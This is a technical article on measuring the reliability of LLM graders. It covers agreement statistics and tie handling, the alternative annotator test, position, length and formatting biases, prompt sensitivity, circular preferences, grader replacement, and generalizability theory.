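*L2-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for language teaching, reports that two graders from different companies agreed on 92.3% of 326 pass or fail verdicts, with a kappa of 0.764. Chance agreement must have been about 67%, as it would be if each grader passed (or failed) about 80% of the items. The benchmark's chosen grader, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had a kappa of 0.719 against human raters and an F1 score of 0.936. F1 combines precision and recall for one category and ignores correct verdicts on the other, so it can look high when most items belong to the first category.

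### Twenty-one graders on three benchmarks

The largest comparison of this kind is *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026), which tested 21 graders from nine providers in March and April 2026. It collected about 541,000 judgments, some of them for separate tests of repeatability and position bias. MT-Bench supplied 2,391 comparisons with human preferences, and JudgeBench supplied 350 items in which one answer is objectively correct, in areas such as maths and coding. RewardBench supplied 2,981 pairs of a chosen and a rejected answer. The table gives kappa for six of the graders, with their rank among the 21 in brackets.

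| Grader | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.511 (1) | 0.841 (2) | 0.898 (1) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.489 (2) | 0.875 (1) | 0.879 (4) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.486 (3) | 0.545 (13) | 0.826 (12) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.465 (5) | 0.283 (20) | 0.769 (17) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.435 (15) | 0.653 (7) | 0.873 (6) |
| Minimax M2.7 | 0.430 (17) | 0.715 (5) | 0.834 (10) |

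Llama 3.3 70B ranks 15 places lower on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench, while Minimax M2.7 ranks 12 places higher. A team that chose its grader based on human preferences could end up with one that is poor at recognising correct proofs or programs. Norman and colleagues recommend testing a grader on at least two benchmarks, one based on preference and one on correctness.

Many of the smaller changes in rank are probably noise. The 21 graders' MT-Bench kappas range from 0.376 to 0.511, so graders next to each other in rank differ by less than 0.01 on average. The 95% margin of error for a single kappa is about 0.03 if the 2,391 items are independent. With JudgeBench's 350 items, it is about 0.08 for a kappa near 0.6. The paper gives no confidence intervals. Norman and colleagues also switched off or limited the reasoning of several models to keep conditions comparable. This may have lowered those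 models' scores on maths and coding, so JudgeBench results with full reasoning could be quite different.

### Why 85% agreement became a kappa of 0.48

Norman and colleagues warn that a grader with 85% agreement on MT-Bench has a kappa of only about 0.48. They attribute the gap to chance agreement, which they put at about one third because MT-Bench has three labels: A, B and tie. But the formula gives a different answer:

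κ = (0.85 − 0.333) / (1 − 0.333) = 0.775

An agreement of 85% gives a kappa of 0.48 only if chance agreement is 71%, which is impossible if the three labels are about equally common. The paper also states that balanced labels raise chance agreement, but they lower it.

The paper's treatment of ties explains this. Its definition of raw agreement excludes every comparison that the human labelled a tie, but its definition of kappa does not, and the appendix lists three possible labels for all 2,391 MT-Bench comparisons. The 85% and the 0.48 therefore appear to describe different sets of comparisons. A grader that rarely declares a tie gets nearly all human-labelled ties wrong, and those errors lower its kappa but not its raw agreement.

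The paper reports neither the share of human ties nor the agreement on all items, so the size of the effect has to come from a reconstruction. Suppose that the grader never declares a tie and that A and B are equally common. If people call 19% of the comparisons ties, the figures fit:

| Items counted | Agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only comparisons where the human chose a winner | 85% | 50% | 0.70 |
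| All comparisons, 19% of them human ties | 69% | 41% | 0.48 |

In this reconstruction, correcting for chance lowers the 85% by 15 points and putting the ties back lowers it by another 22, so the different item sets would explain more than half of the gap. If the grader does declare some ties and gets some of them right, the share of human ties must be higher to produce the same kappa. The reconstructed agreement of 69% is plausible, since Zheng and colleagues found 66% for GPT-4 on the same benchmark with ties included.

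The paper's kappas can also be checked against its agreement figures on the other two benchmarks, RewardBench and JudgeBench. Every RewardBench pair has a winner, and the kappas there are within 0.05 of the values the agreement figures imply if chance agreement is 50%. The JudgeBench figures fit less well. Gemini 3.1 Pro has higher agreement than Claude Opus 4.6 (96.4% against 95.6%) but a lower kappa. The kappa formula implies chance agreement of 77% for Gemini and 65% for Claude, although two graders that match over 95% of the same labels should have nearly the same chance agreement. A difference in which items or verdicts were counted probably affects JudgeBench too.

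Reporting kappa next to raw agreement is still sound advice, but both figures need to cover the same items, and the report should state how ties were handled. One option is to treat a tie as a third label. Another, for a grader whose scores decide between two answers, is to count a tie as half right, because the choice is then a coin toss. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) reports accuracy both without ties and with ties counted as half right, for a grader that often gave two answers the same score. The grader picked the better answer in 67.6% of the pairs it scored differently, but its accuracy was only 55.2% when ties counted as half right.

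### When the human labels are wrong or divided

A grader's kappa of 0.48 against people needs to be compared with how well people agree with each other. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) reports that three experts agreed on 66% of the labels for a set of 120 MT-Bench comparisons, with a multi-rater kappa of 0.49. The item sets differ, so the comparison is rough, but the best graders seem to agree with people on MT-Bench about as well as people agree with each other.

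Label errors distort a grader's measured performance most when one category is rare. Suppose that 100 out of 2,000 answers are bad and that a person mislabels 5% of answers at random. That person labels 190 answers as bad, but only 95 of them are. A perfect grader would reject only those 95, so its measured specificity would be 50%. If three people with the same error rate label every answer and the majority decides, the measured specificity rises to 88%.

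A majority vote helps only if people make their mistakes independently, and it cannot settle a real difference of opinion. On one of the disputed Thai bar examination answers, the three examiners gave 1, 7 and 8 points, an average of 5.3. Three model graders gave between 5.5 and 6, close to the average but not to any examiner's mark. Akarajaradwong and colleagues point out that choosing a grader by its agreement with the panel's average would filter out any grader that shared the strict examiner's reading of the rules, because the other two examiners read them the other way.

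Guerdan and colleagues distinguish three reasons why human ratings vary: people interpret the task differently, they have lapses of attention, and they have to pick one rating when more than one seems reasonable. The third can distort a comparison of graders. For example, many raters might accept either "toxic" or "not toxic" for a comment, but usually choose "not toxic" when they have to pick one. A grader that chooses "toxic" would then agree less with the human labels, even though the raters would accept its verdict.

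Guerdan and colleagues tested how much this matters with five models and a public collection of comments that people had rated for toxicity. The ratings did not record who would have accepted more than one answer, so they varied the assumed share of raters who chose "not toxic" or "hard to say" but would also have accepted "toxic" from 0% to 40%. Choosing the grader by its agreement with the majority label always selected Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the best grader for deciding which comments to filter depended on the assumed share. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was best when the share was 20% or less. At 30%, it made the same decision as people on 55% of comments, while Mistral Small did so on 84%.

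An evaluation can measure whether an item has more than one reasonable rating by asking raters to tick every rating they consider reasonable, or by adding an option such as "maybe" for items where both ratings are reasonable. In the simulations, collecting one rating per item with such an option helped select a grader as well as collecting three without it. The team can then report how often the grader's verdict is among the ratings that people would accept, alongside how often it matches their first choice.

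### The alternative annotator test

Perfect agreement with human labels is the wrong target if those labels are imperfect. The alternative annotator test by Calderon and colleagues measures whether the grader represents a group of people about as well as one of its members does. It requires at least three annotators and usually 50 to 100 items. For verdicts such as pass or fail, it works as follows.

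1. Set one annotator aside. For each item, calculate the share of the remaining annotators who agree with the grader, and the share who agree with the annotator set aside.
2. Give the grader a point if its share is at least as high as the annotator's. Give the annotator a point if the annotator's share is at least as high as the grader's. Both get a point when the shares are equal.
3. Average the points over the items. This gives ρ_grader, the estimated probability that the grader does at least as well as this annotator, and ρ_human, the same for the annotator.
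4. Choose an allowance ε for the lower cost of the grader. Calderon and colleagues use 0.2 when it would replace experts, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers.
5. Use a paired t-test to see whether ρ_grader is significantly greater than ρ_human − ε.
6. Repeat this for every annotator and correct the results for multiple testing. The grader passes if it wins against at least half of the annotators.

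Suppose three people label an answer pass, pass and fail, and the grader passes it. If we set aside the third person, the grader agrees with both others and the third person agrees with neither, so only the grader gets a point. If we set aside the first person, the grader and the first person each agree with one of the other two, so both get a point.

The allowance can decide the result. Suppose that over 100 items an expert does better than the grader on 20, the grader does better on 15, and they are equal on 65. Then ρ_grader is 0.80 and ρ_human is 0.85. With an allowance of 0.2, the p-value is about 0.007 and the grader wins, even though its estimate is lower than the expert's. With an allowance of 0.1, the p-value is about 0.2 and the grader does not win. Passing therefore means that the grader is not worse than a person by more than the allowance.

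The test also assumes that the items are a random sample of the intended use, that the annotators are suited to the task, and that their collective view is a fair substitute for the truth. The last assumption is the most demanding. Calderon and colleagues prove that a grader which always predicts the majority verdict gets the highest possible score, so a grader gains nothing by being right where most annotators are wrong and benefits from sharing their mistakes.

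Failing the test is weaker evidence than passing it, because disagreement among the annotators and small samples both make it harder for a good grader to pass. In the 2025 experiments, no model passed on MT-Bench, although GPT-4o agreed with the majority label on 68% of items, about as often as the experts agreed with each other.

*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) adapts the original test to data in which different people label different items. All three researchers who created the original test also worked on this version. It repeatedly resamples the items, draws three human labels for each, and replaces one of the three with the grader's. The grader passes only if the results show, at the 5% significance level, that the replacement lowers Krippendorff's alpha by less than a set allowance. The allowance is 10% of the human disagreement, which is 1 minus the human alpha, so a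 human alpha of 0.60 gives an allowance of 0.04.

In simulations with known correct labels, this version accepted more of the better-than-human graders than the original test did, and wrongly accepted worse-than-human graders at the same rate. One image data set also had independent correct labels. On that data set, 8 of the 9 model-prompt combinations that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. But when human alpha is below 0.1, even a grader that answers at random can pass, so Omar and colleagues advise against using the test when alpha is below 0.2.

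### Good agreement may not carry over to another use

A grader can agree well enough with reference scores overall and still be poor at the decision it has to make. Landesberg studied best-of-n selection, in which a system writes several answers to one prompt and a grader picks the one to show the user. GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 prompts on a scale from 0 to 100. Its scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores, but picking the highest-scoring answer achieved only 21% of the improvement over a random choice that perfect selection would have achieved.

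The overall correlation was misleading because most of the variation was between prompts: 74% for the grader's scores and 81% for the reference scores. All the answers to one prompt often scored lower than all the answers to another in both sets of scores, which doesn't help in choosing among four answers to the same prompt. Within prompts, the correlation was 0.27. The grader also used only about 20 different scores, so two thirds of the comparisons between answers to the same prompt were ties. In a separate test of 7,000 pairs of answers, the grader achieved 61% of the possible improvement when it compared the two answers directly, and 21% when it scored them separately.

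Landesberg took the reference scores from an earlier data release and does not establish that they are human labels, so the study is not direct evidence that the grader agrees with people. But the argument about variation between and within prompts holds for any reference scores.

Agreement also varies with the kind of question. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small open models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, score 300 answers from 0 to 100, three times each. Nine people scored the same answers without seeing the models' scores. Llama gave exactly the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen did for 92.3%. But the correlation with the average human score was only 0.275 for Llama (95% interval 0.15 to 0.41) and 0.340 for Qwen (0.18 to 0.49). Llama's scores were also 23 points too high on average.

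| Type of question | Llama 3 8B, correlation with people | Qwen2.5 7B, correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| Factual knowledge | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Instruction following | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| Mathematics | 0.03 | 0.51 |
| Reasoning | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| Writing | 0.16 | 0.13 |

Each figure in the table comes from only 60 answers, so small differences mean little, but the gap between Llama's results on facts and on mathematics is large. Both graders are old and small, and the answers came from a version of GPT-2, which is far weaker than any model in use today, so the levels of agreement are no guide to current graders. The nine people also agreed with each other unusually well, with an average correlation of 0.967. By comparison, three legal experts who marked law exams for *LEXam* (2025), a benchmark of legal reasoning, had correlations of 0.66 to 0.75.

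Usami and colleagues found similar unevenness with a newer grader, a compressed version of Qwen3.5 35B. It passed their overall test on 485 pairs of answers, but on the pairs that tested precise instruction following, it chose the answer labelled as better in only 58 of 154 cases. Ties counted as misses, so this isn't necessarily worse than guessing. For a product that mostly handles such instructions, the grader would be much less accurate than the overall result suggests. Reporting error rates for each type of item lets readers judge how the grader would do on their own mix.

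### How often graders match people

Calderon and colleagues observe that many studies that rely on model labels never explicitly measure how well those labels agree with people's. Those that do usually report a figure such as accuracy or F1, but there is no agreed standard for what is good enough. On this view, graders have spread because they are cheap and convenient, often without evidence that their scores are valid for a particular use.

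Some graders do match people when tested. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) tested 54 graders and found that 36 had a correlation of at least 0.80 with human scores. Of those, 27 also passed a second test, which compared their kappa with the typical kappa between people. The other nine failed despite their high correlation, which can happen because correlation ignores a constant error, such as scoring every answer one point too high. In *LEXam*, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro each won against all the experts in the alternative annotator test.

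Omar and colleagues provide the broadest recent evidence, with 18 models and 20 data sets of text, images, audio and video. Graders passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and data set with a standard prompt, and in 95 with the best prompt for each. The second figure is somewhat generous, because trying several prompts gives a grader several chances to pass. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, passing on 16 of the 20 data sets with at least one prompt.

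Whether a grader passed depended heavily on the task. All 11 text graders passed on restaurant reviews, including a Llama model with only 3 billion parameters. None passed on a data set about loneliness, where people agreed closely with each other (alpha of 0.90). With the standard prompt, replacing one of the three human labels with the best grader's lowered alpha to 0.61. Most of the graders that passed with 300 labelled items would have passed with between 70 and 150, so a team can usually check a grader on its own task with a few hundred human labels.

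## Changing the order, the wording and the grader

A grader that favours whichever answer comes first makes the same mistake in every repeat, so more repeats won't reveal the error or average it out. To detect it, a team has to change the condition that causes it without changing the quality of the answers. Swapping two answers, rewording the grading prompt or removing bold type shouldn't change which answer is better. If verdicts change more often than they do between plain repeats, the grader depends on something that shouldn't affect its verdicts. Most of these tests don't need human labels.

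### Swapping the order

Position bias is a tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. To test for it, a team grades every pair of answers twice, once in each order. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) defines a position flip as a case where the swap changes which answer wins.

Suppose a grader compares 100 pairs in both orders and never declares a tie. The same answer wins both times in 80 pairs, the first slot wins both times in 15, and the second slot wins both times in 5. The position flip rate is 20%. The first slot wins 110 of the 200 comparisons, or 55%, so the position bias, measured as the distance from 50%, is 0.05. If each slot had instead won both times in 10 pairs, the flip rate would still be 20% but the bias would be zero. Those flips could be random variation, or an order effect that changes direction from item to item. Repeating the comparisons in a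 fixed order shows how much of the flipping is random.

Norman and colleagues measured self-agreement and order effects on MT-Bench. The table gives four of their graders, with self-agreement as Krippendorff's alpha.

| Grader | Self-agreement | Position flip rate | Position bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 18.9% | 0.192 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 12.2% | 0.125 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.958 | 3.8% | 0.004 |
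| Minimax M2.7 | 0.888 | 18.1% | 0.020 |

Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash were the most self-consistent graders tested, and they also had the largest position biases. Minimax M2.7 flipped its verdict almost as often as Qwen, but its flips mostly cancelled out and it was less self-consistent, which suggests that more of its flips were random.

The bias figures don't quite fit the paper's definition of bias, which is the distance of the first slot's win rate from 0.5. Without ties, that distance can be at most half the flip rate, but for Qwen and Gemini 2.5 Flash the bias figure and the flip rate are about equal. The published figures may be the gap between the two slots' win rates, which is twice that distance. Or ties may count against the first slot, which would make a grader that often declares ties look biased even if it were not.

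The study ran at temperature zero, which raises self-agreement, and with both models' built-in reasoning switched off. Reasoning may reduce order effects, but it does not remove them. In *Tampered ML* (2026), graders chose between a machine-learning research design and a copy with a planted flaw, and often picked the sound design in only one of the two orders. Claude Opus 4.6 had one of the most visible order effects, although its bias on MT-Bench was close to zero. When it was right in only one order, its explanation in that order identified the flaw 92% of the time, according to a second model that read the explanations. The order therefore seems to have affected whether it noticed the flaw, and it was rarely right just because it favoured one position.

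Other graders' order effects also depend on the task. *BayesJudge* (2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on SummEval, a collection of machine-written news summaries with human ratings. When each pair was shown in both orders, the grader chose whichever summary came second for 794 pairs and whichever came first for only one. On MT-Bench, Norman and colleagues found a position bias of just 0.041 for the same model. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), which compares replies containing advertising, most of the eight graders favoured the second version, Llama 4 Maverick favoured the first, and GPT-5.4 showed no clear preference. Harder items often increase the bias. Llama 3.3 70B's position flip rate rose from 7.7% on MT-Bench to 25.3% on the harder JudgeBench, though Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 3.8% to 2.2%. According to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), position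 bias is strongest when the answers are close in quality, as they often are when a team compares two versions of one system.

Yagubyan reports that GPT-4o-mini favoured answer A on 21 of 29 questions (72%) and interprets this as a preference for the first position. But GPT-4o-mini had also written every answer A, so the result could also reflect a preference for its own writing, as Yagubyan acknowledges. On SummEval, the same grader favoured the second position instead, choosing it in both orders 273 times, compared with 27 times for the first position.

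Grading each pair in both orders and averaging the results removes a constant preference for one slot from the win rate, because each answer occupies each slot once. If two calls per pair cost too much, randomising the order removes the bias on average but adds noise.

When an evaluation needs a single verdict per pair, a common rule is to declare a tie if the two orders give different verdicts. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested this rule with five graders. Agreement with human labels rose by 0.7 to 4.7 points on MT-Bench but fell by 1.5 to 11.1 points on LLMBar, a set of pairs in which one answer is clearly better and the other has superficial appeal. Much of this contrast comes from the scoring, because a tie is always wrong on LLMBar but could be correct on MT-Bench, where people had called 24% of the pairs ties. A grader that picks a different answer in each order is right in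 exactly one of them, so counting its tie as half right would remove the penalty on LLMBar.

### Comparing an answer with itself

Another test puts the same answer in both slots, so the only correct verdict is a tie. Usami and colleagues call a preference between identical answers "dark current", after the signal that a light sensor produces in the dark. One grader, gpt-oss-120b, chose a winner in 2 of 102 identical pairs. The 95% upper bound on its true rate is 6.0%, so the true rate could still be above 5%.

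Passing the test is weak evidence, because a grader can easily see that two texts are the same. Usami and colleagues also wrote 60 pairs of answers that differed in wording but met the same requirements. Three small graders had declared ties on all 40 identical, non-blank pairs. Llama 3.1 8B chose the same slot in both orders for 58 of the 60 reworded pairs. Qwen2.5 14B did so for 32 and chose the same answer both times for another 27. Qwen2.5 32B chose the same slot for only five, but for another 21 it declared a tie in one order and a winner in the other. The pairs came from only ten tasks, so the exact rates matter less than the contrast with the identical pairs.

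This weakens Soumik's conclusion that position bias is now negligible, which is based only on comparisons of identical answers. None of the five graders had a bias above 0.04 on that test, but Norman and colleagues found a bias of 0.125 on real answers for one of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Soumik's other data also show order effects. When GPT-4o's verdicts on about 400 MT-Bench pairs had to agree in both orders, its ties rose from 14 to 83.

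A grader that always declares a tie would pass every test of this kind, so the test set also needs pairs with a known winner. Qwen2.5 32B never preferred one of two identical answers with either a neutral prompt or a stricter one. But it chose the answer labelled as better 82% of the time with the neutral prompt and only 59% with the stricter one, mainly because it declared far more ties.

Blank answers need a separate check if they can reach the grader. Llama 3.1 8B chose a winner in all 80 pairs of blank answers but made no such error on the 40 identical non-blank texts. Pooling the two sets would give a false-preference rate of 67%, even though every error came from blank answers.

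### Rewording the prompt

A team can test sensitivity to wording by writing several grading prompts with the same meaning and running each on the same answers. Because verdicts also vary when nothing changes, the cost of rewording is

agreement between repeats of one prompt − agreement between different prompts

*JudgeSense* (2026) applies this baseline to 880 items and 25 graders. Rewording lowered agreement on all four of its tasks. The largest drop was 0.181, when graders scored on an ordered scale, and the next largest was 0.057. If a grader's self-agreement is already low, rewording can't lower agreement much further, so a small drop doesn't show that the grader is stable.

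Yagubyan tried two prompts on ten questions with two graders, running each combination 20 times. The majority verdict differed between the prompts in 5 of the 20 grader-question pairs. If the pairs were independent, the 95% interval for this rate would be about 9% to 49%. Some of the differences may be noise, since a majority of 20 votes can change on a close item even with the same prompt. Only one prompt asked the grader to work step by step, so the prompts differed in more than phrasing.

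In a limited test on LLMBar, Yang and colleagues found that stronger graders were more stable across prompts and that the ranking of model families stayed the same. A team can reduce the effect of wording by averaging over several prompts. It should choose them before seeing the results, or it could pick those that favour its own system. If system Y leads system X by eight points with one prompt and by two with another, the report should give both figures.

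### Circular preferences

When a team compares three or more systems in pairs, the verdicts can form a circle in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. No ranking fits all three verdicts, so at least one must be wrong if the answers differ in overall quality.

*Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (Gupta and Kumar, 2026) looked for circular preferences on SummEval, where a grader prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Eight systems each summarized 30 documents, and four graders compared each pair of summaries three times on each of four criteria. The eight systems form 56 groups of three per document. For coherence, between 0.8% and 4.1% of these groups were circular, depending on the grader. Random guessing would make 25% circular, because three comparisons have eight possible outcomes and two of them are circular.

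Gupta and Kumar emphasise that circles affected many more documents: 33% to 50% had at least one for coherence, and the share reached 67% for one grader on fluency. Even a low rate affects many documents when each has 56 groups. If circles occurred independently at the lowest rate, 0.8%, about 36% of documents would have at least one, close to the 33% found for that grader. Mistral Small had the highest rate. An even spread would have put a circle in about 90% of documents, but only half had one, so its circles were concentrated in a minority of documents. In the worst case, 30% of the groups for one document were circular.

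Removing the circles by reversing as few verdicts as possible didn't make the rankings more accurate. Compared with a simple ranking by win rate, agreement with the human ranking rose for one grader, fell for another and stayed the same for the other two. In both cases where it changed, only one pair of systems had swapped places. A better use of the test is to find the documents with many circles and have people check them.

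A grader whose preferences contain no circles can still be invalid. For example, one that always prefers the longer answer ranks answers consistently, but by length.

### Length and formatting

Studies disagree about how much length still affects graders. Norman and colleagues report almost no effect for any of their 21 graders and recommend giving it less attention in standard pairwise grading. Soumik found large effects in some models, and even larger effects of formatting, which Norman and colleagues did not test. Both studies included the same five models:

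| Grader | Norman and colleagues: correlation between length and verdict | Soumik: preference for the longer answer | Soumik: preference for the formatted answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0025 | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.0009 | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.0035 | −0.12 | +0.68 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0011 | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| GPT-4o | 0.0031 | −0.04 | +0.10 |

The numbers measure different things. Norman and colleagues correlated the difference in length between real pairs of MT-Bench answers with the verdict. Real answers also differ in quality, so this correlation mixes the effect of length with the effects of whatever else varies with it. Soumik built pairs in which an unbiased grader should declare a tie. One set paired short answers with longer versions that added no new facts, and the other paired plain text with the same content in headings, lists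 and bold type. The score is the share of verdicts for the longer or formatted version minus the share for the other. Almost nothing else separates the two answers, so the score shows the bias at its strongest, and +0.44 does not mean that length decides 44% of ordinary comparisons.

The correlations are also suspiciously small. All 21 are below 0.011, yet with 2,391 pairs, the correlation between two unrelated quantities would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.02. Even an unbiased grader would probably show some positive correlation, because longer answers are often more complete. The two orders may have cancelled out, which would happen if the calculation swapped the verdicts but not the lengths. The published definition does not make clear whether it did.

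Soumik's length scores have problems too. With 50 pairs, the margin of error is up to 0.28, so Claude's apparent preference for short answers could be chance. In 16 pairs, the version meant to be longer was actually shorter, so Soumik rescored the pairs by actual length. The paper's main claims still include a preference for concise answers in all the models, which contradicts the corrected results. On 25 other pairs, where the shorter answer was an incomplete copy of the longer one, all five graders chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time. This means they can recognise when extra length is useful, even if some of them also reward filler.

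A preference for formatting is a bias only if it exceeds what readers want. Soumik and a volunteer compared 30 of the formatted and plain pairs and chose the formatted version 57% of the time on average. Four of the graders chose it 73% to 97% of the time on the same pairs. With so few pairs, the human figure is uncertain by nearly 20 percentage points, so a grader at 97% clearly favours formatting more than the human readers did, but one at 73% may not. The preference was strongest on technical questions and weakest on creative writing, which suggests part of it reflects a real benefit of lists and headings.

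Other evidence suggests that length still affects grades. Yang and colleagues added the same harmless padding to answers from LLMBar. Their measure of length bias was 0.547 for the smallest Qwen3 model and about 0.13 for the MiniMax models, which is lower but not negligible. A team with human labels can also use the measure in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026), which is the grader's accuracy on pairs where the better answer is longer minus its accuracy on pairs where the better answer is shorter. A grader that is right 90% of the time when the better answer is longer and 70% when it is shorter has a length bias of +0.20.

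On balance, the controlled tests are more convincing than the near-zero correlations, but they also show that the effect differs between models. A team should therefore pad and reformat a sample of its own answers and grade them again. If formatting isn't part of the task, the team can remove it from all answers before grading.

### Replacing the grader

All of these errors can change when the grader changes. In July 2026, Yang and colleagues compared four sizes of Qwen3 and four successive releases of MiniMax as graders. The second-smallest Qwen3 model was more accurate than the smallest on LLMBar (62% against 46%) and on comparisons from Chatbot Arena. No other step to the next size or release made a significant difference after correction for multiple testing. A different model graded best on each of the three pairwise data sets.

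Two graders with similar accuracy are not necessarily interchangeable. If each is right on 85% of items with two possible verdicts, they can still disagree on up to 30% of them. Yagubyan's two graders had nearly the same average flip rate but favoured the same answer on only 22 of 29 questions (76%, with a kappa of 0.51). *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), which compares neighbouring versions of the same models, describes a more unusual failure in Mistral 3.2, whose written explanations stayed intact while its scoring broke down. A comparison of accuracy would not have revealed this.

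The grader should stay the same within a comparison because errors cancel out when they affect both versions of a model equally, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) points out.

If a grader scored system X last month and a new release of that grader scores system Y today, the gap between the scores combines a change of system with a change of grader. Regrading X's saved answers with the new release separates the two. It also helps to grade both systems with a model from another company, to check whether Y still leads.

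### What RAND's test kit automates

Creating altered answers by hand is slow. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes free software from the research institute RAND that automates much of this. The user supplies a data set and a grader with its prompt and rubric. A language model then writes altered versions of the answers, another model can check them, and a person can accept, edit or reject each one. The software runs the grader on the resulting answers and reports pass rates, confidence intervals and costs.

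The software makes some changes that should not affect the score: extra blank lines, spaces or indentation, a paraphrase of the answer, and a longer or shorter version with the same facts. It makes others that should affect the score, such as a rewrite that clearly breaks the rubric. It also repeats identical requests and writes answers aimed at each level of a scale. For AI agents, it edits records of their actions to add or remove violations. The published tests do not swap the order of two answers, reword the grading prompt or check for circular preferences, so a team has to add those tests itself.

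Dev and colleagues released the software in February 2026. In their trial, none of the graders was reliable on all four benchmarks, but most tests used only about ten items, so one item could change a result by ten percentage points. They conclude that layout changes disrupt grading more than paraphrasing does. On school essays scored from 1 to 6, the average match with the expected score was 35% to 53% after layout changes and 60% after paraphrasing. But it was only 37.5% with no changes, so these figures do not show that layout changes made the grading worse. On one of the safety benchmarks, paraphrasing worsened the grading more than layout changes did.

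The agent tests used 16 records with planted violations. Claude Opus 4.5 caught 11 of them, and the other three graders caught 14 each. The gap is too small to rank the graders, but a team can use the same test to find which violations its own grader misses.

### Matching the test to the error

| Error | Test | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Favours one position | Grade each pair in both orders, and compare the flips with repeats in a fixed order | Average both orders, or randomise the order |
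| Finds a winner between equal answers | Compare identical answers, then differently worded answers of equal quality | Allow ties and revise the prompt, then check that the grader still finds known winners |
| Depends on the prompt's wording | Run several prompts with the same meaning, and compare with repeats of one prompt | Choose the prompts in advance and average over them |
| Gives circular preferences | Count the circles among groups of three systems | Rank by win rate against all systems, and have people check items with many circles |
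| Rewards length | Add padding, or compare accuracy when the better answer is longer and when it is shorter | Revise the rubric and test again; report results separately by length |
| Rewards formatting | Grade the same content with and without formatting | Remove formatting from all answers if it is not part of the task |
| Depends on the choice or version of grader | Grade the same saved answers with another grader | Use one grader within a comparison, and regrade old answers when it changes |

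## Finding where the error comes from

Swapping the order of answers or replacing the grader shows whether that one change affects the scores, but not whether it matters more than the choice of questions or the random variation between runs. A team can therefore spend its budget on the wrong remedy. Generalizability theory, a method from educational testing, measures several sources of variation in one experiment. Lee Cronbach and three colleagues set it out in a 1972 book, *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements*, but most work on model graders cites Robert Brennan's 2001 textbook.

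### Splitting a score into parts

In this theory, a facet is a condition of measurement that could have been different, such as the item, the grader, the wording of the prompt or the repeat. Suppose several systems answer the same items, and several graders score every answer. Each score is then a sum:

score = mean + system + item + grader + system × item + system × grader + item × grader + system × item × grader + random variation

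The × sign marks an interaction, an effect specific to a particular combination. Suppose the mean score is 6 out of 10, system Y averages 0.5 above it, answers to question 12 average 2 below it, and one grader's scores average 0.5 below it. Adding these differences to the mean gives an expected score of 4 when that grader scores Y's answer to question 12. If the grader gives it a 7, the interactions and random variation account for the other 3 points.

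| Part of the score | Example | Does it affect the gap between X and Y? |
|---|---|---|
| System | Y's answers are better on average | Yes, this is the gap to measure |
| Item | Question 12 is hard for every system | No |
| Grader | One grader is strict with every answer | No |
| System × item | Y is unusually good at question 12 | Yes |
| System × grader | One grader likes Y's style | Yes |
| Item × grader | One grader is strict on question 12, whoever answers it | No |
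| System × item × grader | One grader dislikes Y's answer to question 12 in particular | Yes |
| Random variation | The score would change on another run | Yes |

The last column assumes that both systems answer the same items and have the same graders, so effects that raise or lower both scores equally cancel out. In *Generalizability Theory*, Brennan (1992) calls the error that remains in a comparison "relative". The error in a score taken on its own, such as "94% of answers are safe", is "absolute" and includes every source of variation except the system itself.

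The variance of each part is called a variance component. The parts are independent in this model, so the components add up to the total variance of a single score.

### Running a crossed pilot

To estimate the components, a team runs a small pilot with a crossed design, in which every grader scores every system's answer to every item. If one grader scored only system X and another only system Y, the team could not tell a better system from a more generous grader.

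The calculation starts from mean squares. Each mean square measures how much a set of averages varies. Mean squares are scaled so that they would all be about equal if the scores contained only the residual, which is the variation that no other part explains. In an exercise by Brennan, 100 people, who take the place of the systems, answer five essay questions, and six raters mark every answer once.

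| Source | Mean square | Calculation | Variance component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 6.20 | (6.20 − 1.60 − 0.26 + 0.16) / (5 × 6) | 0.15 |
| Question | 57.60 | (57.60 − 1.60 − 8.16 + 0.16) / (100 × 6) | 0.08 |
| Rater | 28.26 | (28.26 − 0.26 − 8.16 + 0.16) / (100 × 5) | 0.04 |
| Person × question | 1.60 | (1.60 − 0.16) / 6 | 0.24 |
| Person × rater | 0.26 | (0.26 − 0.16) / 5 | 0.02 |
| Question × rater | 8.16 | (8.16 − 0.16) / 100 | 0.08 |
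| Residual | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

The person × rater row, for example, has a mean square of 0.26, of which the residual alone would produce 0.16. The remaining 0.10 comes from raters who rank people differently. Each person-rater average covers five questions, so dividing 0.10 by 5 gives the variance for a single score. The largest component is person × question, which means that a person's rank depends heavily on which questions are asked, and adding raters would do little to change that.

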